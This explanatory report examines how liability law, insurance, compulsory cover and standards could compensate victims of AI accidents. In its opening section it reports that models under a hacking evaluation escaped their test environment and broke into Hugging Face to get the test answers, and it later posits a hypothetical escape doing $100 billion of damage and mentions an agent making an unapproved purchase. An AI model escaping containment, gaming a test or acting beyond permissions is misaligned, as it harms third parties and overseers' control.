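# How evaluators, insurers and industry bodies could share the risk of AI accidents and compensate the injured

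## How liability and insurance apply to an AI accident

When an AI system causes harm, the cost may fall on the injured person, the company whose system did the damage, that company's insurer, the rest of the industry or the taxpayer. Liability law sometimes lets an injured person get a court to make someone else pay. Insurance lets whoever might have to pay transfer part of that risk to a company that collects smaller, regular payments from many customers. Other organisations affect how liability and insurance work. Evaluators test AI systems from outside, standard-setters write down what a careful company does, and industry pools and government funds can pay where a single insurer cannot. Most of these arrangements were developed for fire, factories, cars and nuclear power, and companies and lawmakers are now trying to adapt them to AI.

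### Two accidents

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights. A chatbot on the site wrongly told Moffatt that travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket date. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

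The other accident hurt a company that had no part in the activity that caused it. Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement, but it still did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately off, when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI later found that they had also got into four accounts on four other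 services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Moffatt knew from the start whom to blame and could work out the loss almost to the cent. Hugging Face had neither advantage.

### The parties, and what each can know and pay

Several companies usually stand between an AI model and the person it harms. A developer trains the model, and a few frontier developers train the most capable ones. A deployer, such as Air Canada, uses an AI system in its own business or product. Users give the system instructions, and bystanders are people who never chose to deal with it. One company can have several of these roles. In the July breach, OpenAI had built the models and was also running them.

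| Party | What it can know | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; much less about what each customer connects it to | Large sums at the frontier, though less than the worst accidents could cost |
| Deployer | The job it gave the system, the permissions it granted, the customers it serves | Anything from a bank's resources to a start-up's last month of cash |
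| User | Its own instructions and purposes | Usually little |
| Bystander | Its own loss, and sometimes not who caused it | Bears whatever nobody else pays |
| Evaluator | The results of its tests and audits, as far as the company gives it access | Little beyond its fees and any insurance of its own |
| Insurer | What applicants disclose, past claims, any tests it demands | Up to the limit in the policy |
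| Reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) | How much of one risk has built up across many insurers | Large sums, up to the limits in its own contracts |
| State | What it can compel companies to hand over, and the results of classified tests | More than anyone else, through taxes and borrowing |

The party with the best information often isn't the one that loses money when things go wrong, and evaluators are the clearest example. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that plan and take actions, such as moving money, with little or no human oversight), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) complain that firms selling assurance about AI have no financial stake to match the risk they assess. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it misjudges a customer. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) uses this difference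 to argue for compulsory insurance. The argument depends on the insurer having enough of its own money at risk, and Weil concedes that it would not for the very largest accidents.

Developers' finances are also less secure than their fame suggests. According to EconoFact, the largest AI companies have struggled to buy as much insurance as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits.

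### Liability

Someone harmed by another's wrong usually sues in tort, the branch of law that covers careless driving and defective products. If the claim succeeds, the court awards damages, a sum meant to put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, so his damages were the difference of C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees made up the rest of the award. Damages for a break-in would be harder to calculate, because that would mean putting a figure on staff time, rebuilt machines, specialists' bills and perhaps lost business, and then arguing about which of these the law allows.

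Most tort claims rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that leads to foreseeable harm. For the particular kind at issue, negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that

- the airline owed its customer a duty of care,
- its statement was untrue or misleading,
- it had been careless in making the statement,
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and
- relying on it cost Moffatt money.

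Carelessness was easy to find here, since the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another.

A negligence trial over a frontier model could be spent mostly on whether the defendant was careless. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's technical report describes staff seeing models escape their test environment in late May and letting the evaluation run. A court would want to know who saw this, how serious it looked at the time and how burdensome a pause would have been. The answers matter because a defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, however bad the harm, and the victim is left with the loss.

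Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the payer was careless. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe two forms of it in US law that could apply to AI. Commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, and anyone who carries on an unusual activity that stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care is strictly liable for the foreseeable harm. They also describe a related rule, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and think courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents. People disagree about how far strict liability should reach. If it applied to the July breach, whether OpenAI had to pay would depend much less on the May warning.

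Proof is difficult under either rule because the defendant usually holds the records, but courts can draw inferences to get around this. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal member assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and used Moffatt's figure. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior on a similar inference, that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can find fault from that fact alone, without examining the software. Lior would usually hold frontier developers mainly responsible, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model when their own choices contributed to the harm.

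The defence that an AI acted on its own already looks weak. Air Canada failed when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and a 2025 California law stops defendants from using this defence to escape liability (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

When personal data is stolen, the people affected have traditionally sued the company it was stolen from. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a RAND panel whose members thought such suits could shift towards an AI system's developer when attackers misuse the system.

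### Insurance

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose that 10,000 companies each face a 1% chance every year of losing $1 million, and that these losses are independent of one another. A loss that size might bankrupt a single company, but the group can expect about 100 losses a year, and in nearly every year the total will be between 70 and 130. Each company can therefore replace a small chance of ruin with a predictable premium. If an insurer charges each company $13,000 a year, against an expected loss of $10,000, it will collect enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 600, ignoring its running costs.

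The premium is the price of the policy. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, typically across all claims in a year, and the policyholder pays anything above it. The policyholder normally also pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. Insurers hold reserves, which are money set aside for claims they expect to pay, including claims for accidents that have happened but not yet been reported. They also need capital for unusually bad years, and Trout and colleagues give a once-in-200-years loss as the typical regulatory standard. An insurer can pass some of its risk to a reinsurer.

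A company can insure against its own losses, such as a wiped database, or against its liability to other people. A liability insurer pays when its customer owes damages, so if the law makes nobody liable for an accident, even a large liability policy may pay the injured person nothing.

### What strains it

If all 10,000 losses in the example above came from the same cause and struck together, each company would still have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the average yearly loss would still be $100 million. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the remaining year, against $130 million in premiums. Signing up more customers would make that year's loss larger. Insurers call such losses correlated, and they call the build-up of exposure behind them accumulation risk. AI is prone to correlated losses because so many products run on so few models.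 Trout and colleagues cite a figure of over 80% of deployments for three providers. Weil and colleagues had already raised the concern in 2024 that a single model's failure could hit many applications at once.

Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell safer customers from riskier ones. Suppose half the customers have an expected loss of $5,000 and half $15,000, and the insurer charges everyone $10,000. Some of the safer companies will leave because this is a bad deal for them. The average loss among those who stay then rises, so the insurer raises the premium, and more of the safer companies leave. Two AI voice agents that give financial advice can look identical from outside even if only one has filters on its answers and a human checking the risky ones, so an insurer needs a way to check for such safeguards.

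Once a company is insured, it may take less care because someone else will pay for an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. The simplest remedy is a deductible. An insurer can also make cover depend on precautions, if it can check them.

The last problem is that a defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so it is worth up to that much to society to prevent it. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million, a twentieth as much. The threat of damages therefore gives it far too little reason to be careful, and it has little reason to insure against a judgment it could never pay. Weil argues that the largest harms from AI greatly exceed what AI companies would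 fetch in liquidation. An insurer can have the same problem, since it too can lose only what it is worth.

### Preventing accidents, spreading their cost and compensating victims

Liability and insurance can help prevent accidents, spread their cost over many people, and get money to the injured. An arrangement that does one of these well may do another badly.

The demands made of OpenAI after the July breach mostly aim to prevent further accidents rather than compensate Hugging Face. Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. In September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California.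 According to Lotz, the group wants a court order against unauthorised access to other people's computers, and its founder hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. The order could fully succeed without compensating Hugging Face for its clean-up.

Other arrangements can compensate the injured without giving developers more reason to be careful. If Hugging Face had insured its own systems, its insurer might have paid quickly, but OpenAI would have paid nothing unless that insurer then pursued it for the money. A taxpayer-funded scheme could look after victims very well and still give developers no more reason to be careful. Liability insurance sold at one price to everybody spreads the cost and compensates people, but it encourages carelessness. Charging safer customers less would help, and the RAND panellists thought insurers were well placed to do it, but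 it works only if the insurer can tell who is safer.

### Three hypothetical cases

Three invented accidents, with invented figures, bring out different parts of the problem.

In the payments case, a wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent mixes up a batch of invoices and sends $2 million to the wrong people, some of whom spend it before anyone notices. This kind of loss is fairly easy to insure. Trout and colleagues list the features that make a risk insurable, including many independent customers, accidental losses with a definite time, amount and cause, and calculable odds. The payments case has most of these, though insurers can still only guess at the odds. The parties will argue about whether the wholesaler should have had a person check large transfers, whether the company that supplied the agent sold a defective product, and which policy, if any, covers the mistake.

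The shared-model case begins with a defect in one widely used model. In the same week, agents at 5,000 deployers harm those deployers' customers, at an average cost of $200,000 per deployer, or $1 billion in all. Each claim on its own looks much like the payments case. But an insurer that covers 500 of these deployers owes $100 million at once, and it may have priced every policy as if the deployers' risks were independent. Losses from this type of failure can be even larger. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with one security company's faulty software update, in the tens of billions of dollars.

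In the containment case, a frontier model escapes a developer's test environment and does $100 billion of damage to strangers' systems. It resembles the July breach, but with far greater damage. The victims have no contract with the developer, had no chance to ask for precautions, and may not learn for days or weeks whose model it was. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes above about $50 billion. If the developer carried a $1 billion policy, it would pay one cent for each dollar of harm, and the developer's own value might well collapse just as the claims arrived. Other developers or the state would have to pay the rest, or the victims would bear the loss themselves.

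## Deciding who is liable and who must be able to pay

Liability insurance pays only what the insured company legally owes. Anyone who wants to use it to compensate the victims of AI accidents therefore has to start by asking which company must legally pay for which harm, and whether that company will have the money when the claim arrives.

### Four liability rules

The main options are negligence, product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and channelled liability. Under channelled liability, a statute names one party in advance to pay for every accident of a certain kind, and victims cannot sue anyone else.

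In the payments case, where a wholesaler's AI agent sends $2 million to the wrong people, all four would probably leave the loss with the wholesaler. US negligence law imposes a general duty to take care not to injure people or damage their property, but no such duty for purely financial losses. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. A lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, and it recovered nothing because it had no special relationship with them. The wholesaler does have a relationship with the company that sold it the agent, but it is governed by a contract that the seller probably wrote. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the client.

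The other liability rules wouldn't help the wholesaler either. US product liability covers harm to people and property, which doesn't normally include money sent to the wrong account. Paying invoices wouldn't count as an abnormally dangerous activity, and proposals for channelling liability are about catastrophes. However large the seller's liability policy, it wouldn't cover the wholesaler's loss, so the wholesaler would need to insure its own money.

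Small versions of this accident have already happened. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unapproved purchases. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close part of the gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. That would help someone whom an agent had defrauded, but not a wholesaler whose agent had merely mixed up invoices.

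Victims have a better negligence claim in the containment case, where a frontier model escapes from a test and does $100 billion of damage to strangers' systems. The general duty of care applies when a company's own systems are damaged, though courts may disagree about whether wiped data counts as property. The company can also claim for the business it lost as a result, but its customers, who lost only a service, usually have no claim. The victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the escape. In Ramakrishnan's account, Weil expects causation to be hard to prove because the model is too opaque for anyone to trace whether one more round of testing would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, replying that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims,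 as they did in asbestos cases.

US product liability would not apply to the containment case, because the developer had neither sold nor distributed the model. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities seems to fit better, but the victims would have to persuade a court to extend it. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, but that rule wouldn't protect the developer, which was running the model itself. Courts are also reluctant to apply it to common activities, and as more companies build models that can hack, it gets harder to call the activity uncommon.

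Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes channelled liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Under the scheme, which copies nuclear law, the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap. Victims would have only one defendant to sue and would not have to prove carelessness. Insurers would benefit too. If victims could sue a cloud provider, an evaluator and a deployer over the same accident, each would need its own policy, and insurers would have to hold capital several times over for the same loss. With only the developer liable, insurers could put all of that capital behind one larger policy.

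Channelling liability to the developer gives everyone else less reason to be careful. Trout responds that the developer can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and increasingly so as models act with less human direction. This argument is convincing for the containment case, which involves no deployer, but weaker where a deployer switches off a safeguard or a testing firm does its work badly. Ramakrishnan would hold such companies liable alongside the developer, at least when their failings are serious enough.

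### Should a careful developer pay?

Weil argued in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that a victim who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current US law, not building the system doesn't count as one. A developer that took every known precaution would then owe nothing if its model caused an injury nobody knew how to prevent. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that injury, which would give it a reason to delay building the system until someone knew how to prevent such injuries.

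Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, because courts sometimes find that something was too dangerous to do at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a developer that told a jury it had no way to stop its model from misbehaving would risk punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

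Ramakrishnan's deeper worry is that strict liability could lead developers to withhold useful abilities. A model that can find flaws in software, for example, helps both attackers and defenders. A strictly liable developer would pay for every attack but collect only a fraction of the model's value to defenders, so it might withhold the ability even if it did more good than harm. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be targeted precisely enough to work, which seems justified. But the worry applies mainly to models that a developer releases. Making a developer pay for every break-in during its own tests wouldn't stop it from releasing useful tools, although it might discourage some testing.

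Negligence and strict liability could differ little in practice. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, and a stronger version of the proposal would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either change would bring negligence closer to strict liability, though a careful developer might still avoid liability.

### The law in December 2026

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. It is still unsettled whether an AI model is a product. Haykel notes that US courts have typically treated software as a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product for product liability purposes. The case settled before any appeals court could rule on the question. A 2025 Senate bill,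 the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim against developers.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules dating from 1985. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after 9 December but repealed the old rules from that day, so neither set would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed the date.

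The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

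A company that sells another company's software under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. The victim may claim the whole sum from either. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what they owe the victim, so a member state could not simply adopt Trout's cap for these claims. A company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter a great deal for AI, although member states have some freedom to remove it.

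These rules protect only individuals, and only against certain losses: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. The wholesaler in the payments case gets nothing, because it is a company and has lost only money. Most of the damage in the containment case would be to businesses, which would also get nothing. Someone whose home computer was wrecked might have a claim, but the developer could reply that it had never put the model on the market or into service. The directive covers companies that build products for their own use if they first use them commercially inside the EU, so a test in California would probably not qualify.

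Member states also have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, since updated) reports that by August 2026 Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed their laws and eight other countries had published bills. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions because its members fear national courts will apply them differently.

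The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, but it withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the question divides even the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. For now, a European company that suffered damage in the containment case would have to rely on its own country's law on fault.

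### When the liable company cannot pay

Suppose a judgment-proof firm is worth $10 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the firm. As Weil pointed out in Noema, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

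Now suppose the law requires the firm to carry $50 billion of cover. The insurer would lose an average of $50 million a year, on top of the firm's own $10 million, so it would have to charge at least $50 million a year for the policy. If it cuts the price for safer firms in proportion to the risk, the same precaution becomes worth $30 million a year to the firm, six times as much as before but still far below $500 million.

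Limited assets also affect the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. From those figures we can calculate what each regime would cost the developer under strict liability, including safety spending and the average loss from a catastrophe. The last column assumes $50 billion of compulsory cover, priced to match the risk exactly.

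| Safety regime | Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to developer, uninsured | Total cost to developer, insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $560 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $325 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $255 million |

An uninsured developer does best with the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one would cost only $190 million more and reduce the expected harm by $1.8 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. On these figures, whether it does depends on how much care courts require. If they accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, since it would pay $50 million rather than $60 million. If they required the comprehensive regime, the developer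 would be better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Compulsory insurance makes the comprehensive regime the cheapest even under strict liability. This objection to strict liability is then much weaker, provided that the insurer can tell which regime a developer really follows.

### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil thinks the law has to require such a policy because a judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy one voluntarily. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might do. Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would leave insurers to judge particular models.

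Trout gives further reasons to make insurance compulsory. The developers that get ahead may well be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move fastest and spend least on safety. If they must buy insurance, they pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk rather than their own. Requiring insurance also stops safer developers from dropping out of the insurance market, which limits adverse selection and spreads the risk more widely. And insurers with a lot to lose have reason to inspect their customers.

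Weil and Trout disagree about what the insurance requirement should cover. Weil wants it to cover the harms that private insurers can realistically pay for, and would deal with the worst catastrophes by other means. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors a narrow requirement for catastrophic losses at a few major developers. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the money a captive pays out may be the developer's own. Focusing on large losses makes sense because a firm worth $10 billion would bear all of a $20 million loss even without the requirement. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from demand for AI insurance, although it did not fund the paper.

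The most common objection is that small firms couldn't afford the premiums. Weil replies that an industry that can raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can pay for the risks it creates, and that if a high premium forces a developer to slow down, the system is working. That reply is fair for frontier developers but not for a start-up with a modest product. Weil's 2024 proposal suits start-ups better because the required cover grows with a system's dangerous capabilities. Trout adds that very few companies will end up developing frontier AI anyway. That may be right, but it is unlikely to reassure people who worry about concentration in the industry.

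Cover may also be unavailable at any price. Even the largest AI companies have struggled to buy as much as they want, and requiring cover that nobody sells would in effect ban the activity that needs it. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any record of losses. Trout expects that a cap, channelling and a shared pool would help insurers offer more. These points suggest that supply would grow, but they don't show that it would reach $50 billion. Unless a legislature intends a ban, it would be wise to start with an amount that insurers will sell and raise it over time.

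Compulsory insurance would give insurers almost a veto over who can build frontier models. Weil sees this as an advantage, because developers could train or deploy a model only if they persuaded a more cautious outsider to cover it. Trout recognises the danger of a monopoly and suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer. Neither remedy fully answers Ramakrishnan's worry about useful models, because an insurer pays for accidents but doesn't share in the public benefits, so it may refuse to cover a model that would do more good than harm.

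Finally, insurance attracts lawsuits, because victims have more reason to sue a company with a $50 billion policy than a bankrupt one. In a real catastrophe, the policy exists to pay such claims. The worry is more serious for routine disputes, where an insurer might settle weak claims to save legal costs. This is a reason to prefer Trout's narrower requirement. Channelling would also reduce litigation, since victims would have only one company to sue and there would be no dispute about fault.

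### Punitive damages for near misses

Even $50 billion of cover would leave most of a trillion-dollar loss uncompensated. Weil first proposed, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that developers should pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse, the court would award compensation for the actual harm, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

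Without insurance, the firm worth $10 billion in the earlier example would leave other people to bear $990 million of its $1 billion in expected yearly harm, and no court could make it pay that amount. Suppose the same careless practices also lead, about once in ten years, to a break-in that does $20 million of damage. To make the firm bear the full risk, a court would have to award about $9.9 billion in punitive damages for each break-in, nearly 500 times the harm done. The firm could just about pay. If break-ins happened only once in 20 years, the award would have to be $19.8 billion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if near misses like these were rare.

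Courts would have to change the law in two ways to make such awards, because US courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Some plaintiffs might be able to show recklessness. In the July breach, for example, a plaintiff could argue that it was reckless to let the evaluation continue after models had escaped in May. But the plaintiff would still have to persuade the court to count a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route, partly because courts couldn't make these changes for AI alone, and partly because a statute would warn developers in advance. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be valid.

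A court would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, how bad it would have been, and how often near misses happen, which nobody can yet do with confidence. Most importantly, it would need to know whether the precautions that would have prevented the break-in would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Weil wants the award to depend heavily on this, and hopes AI safety researchers can help estimate it. If the award ignored it, developers might learn to avoid the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

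They might also learn to hide them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer that faced a $9.9 billion award over a $20 million break-in would have a strong reason to keep the break-in secret.

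## Setting standards and sharing accident data

An insurer can charge careful companies less only if it knows what careful companies do and how often they still have accidents. Finding this out costs money, and most of the benefit goes to other insurers. Suppose a $20 million research project would save each of 20 insurers $5 million in claims. Together they would save $100 million, but none would spend $20 million to save $5 million. Each would pay $1 million if the other 19 did the same, and an industry body can collect the money.

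Accident records have the same problem. In the earlier example, 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a loss every year. An insurer that covers 500 of them expects five claims a year and could easily see two or eight by luck. If the true rate rose by half, the insurer might need three or four years of claims to be sure. If twenty such insurers pooled their records, they would know within a year. Pooling would help even more in the shared-model case, where a defect in one model harms the customers of 5,000 deployers in the same week. Each insurer might notice a few odd claims, but only someone looking at all the claims would quickly spot that they involved the same model.

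### Writing a standard and keeping it current

A standard is a written set of requirements that someone can check. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), expert committees draft each standard, and ISO's members, which are national standards bodies, comment and vote on the text. The whole process usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, asks the public to comment on its drafts but decides the final text itself. A private company can change its own standard at any time.

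Standards need to be written quickly because AI changes quickly. Trout and colleagues point out that a standard with specific requirements needs constant revision, while one that calls for "best practices" stays current longer but gives companies and auditors little guidance. NIST has tried to speed up the process by preparing early drafts, called "Zero Drafts", for standards committees to work from.

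Standards also differ in what an auditor must check. Under a management standard, the auditor checks whether the company has a suitable process, such as a policy for testing chatbots before release. A performance standard sets a result the system must achieve, such as giving false answers to no more than 1% of test questions. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes. A company with an excellent process can still build a bad chatbot. But a test result applies only to the version tested, while a good process should still work after the next update.

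### Four standards for AI

Trout and colleagues compare four standards that a company using AI agents might adopt. Two come from ISO and NIST. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, runs the third, STAR for AI, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns the fourth, AIUC-1. They use hallucination as the test item for the comparison, meaning cases where an AI system makes up something false and presents it as fact, as Air Canada's chatbot did with its refund rule.

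| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and first release | ISO, 2023 | NIST, 2023 | Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | AIUC, 2025 |
| Revision cycle | Several years, probably five | Several years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Tests | Requires reliability testing, with no pass mark | Recommends reliability testing, with no pass mark | Requires reliability testing, with no pass mark | Requires a pass in standardised tests, run quarterly |
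| Certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination | No specific requirement; the company defines and documents its own checks | Names it as a risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | A general requirement to check outputs covers it, without prescribing how | Requires specific safeguards and a pass in outside tests |

Under ISO 42001, Air Canada would have had to document how it checked its chatbot, but could have chosen the checks itself. Under AIUC-1, it would have needed safeguards such as citations showing customers where an answer came from and a filter that compares answers with source documents. It would also have had to pass an outside evaluator's tests. AIUC-1's requirements look much more likely to have caught the mistake, since the chatbot's answer contradicted another page of the airline's website.

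Trout and colleagues concede that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the others, and that its requirements change fairly often. It is also narrower, because it covers companies that deploy AI agents but has no requirements for the model and cloud providers they depend on. In the shared-model case, all 5,000 deployers could hold AIUC-1 certificates and still fail in the same week. The four would help even less in the containment case, because none of them sets a pass mark for keeping a frontier model inside its test environment.

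Three of the comparison's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict and say that they judged every standard on the same points, using only its published text. Their co-authors checked the section for accuracy but take no position on AIUC-1's merits. The descriptions of the rival standards seem fair. NIST itself calls its framework voluntary, and ISO 42001 lets a company leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission. The conflict matters more for the choice of what to compare. The comparison covers frequent updates, technical detail and pass marks, which are AIUC-1's selling points, and hallucination, for which AIUC-1 has a dedicated requirement. AIUC-1 would look worse in a comparison of who can change each standard and who profits from its adoption.

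Companies can also capture a standard they don't own. In 1980, US makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its National Electrical Code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. Frontier developers could do something similar more quietly, since they have much of the relevant expertise. They might favour requirements that they already meet but smaller rivals could not afford, or requirements too vague to constrain anyone.

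Trout and colleagues think insurers can counter this. Insurers pay when their customers harm the public, and those customers don't want needless burdens, so insurers have reason to want standards that work without costing too much. This argument works well for the payments case but is weak for the containment case, where the developer's policy would cover only a small fraction of the damage. Its insurer would therefore have little financial reason to insist on a standard that would prevent the rest.

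### Precedents from fire, cars and anaesthesia

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No general law required its mark, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also set up, then required in its electrical code that certain products be certified, or "listed", by an approved testing organisation such as UL. States and cities that adopt the code make this requirement law.

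Safety standards can be developed and adopted within a few years. In 1995, UL investigated a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It issued a standard for the device in late 1996, and the electrical code required it from 1999. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements in wiring and appliances may explain much of the drop.

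Four years from investigation to legal requirement is fast for building safety. But Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean about twelve doublings in four years. A company may also change its AI agent every few weeks, whereas a circuit breaker stays the same after UL tests it.

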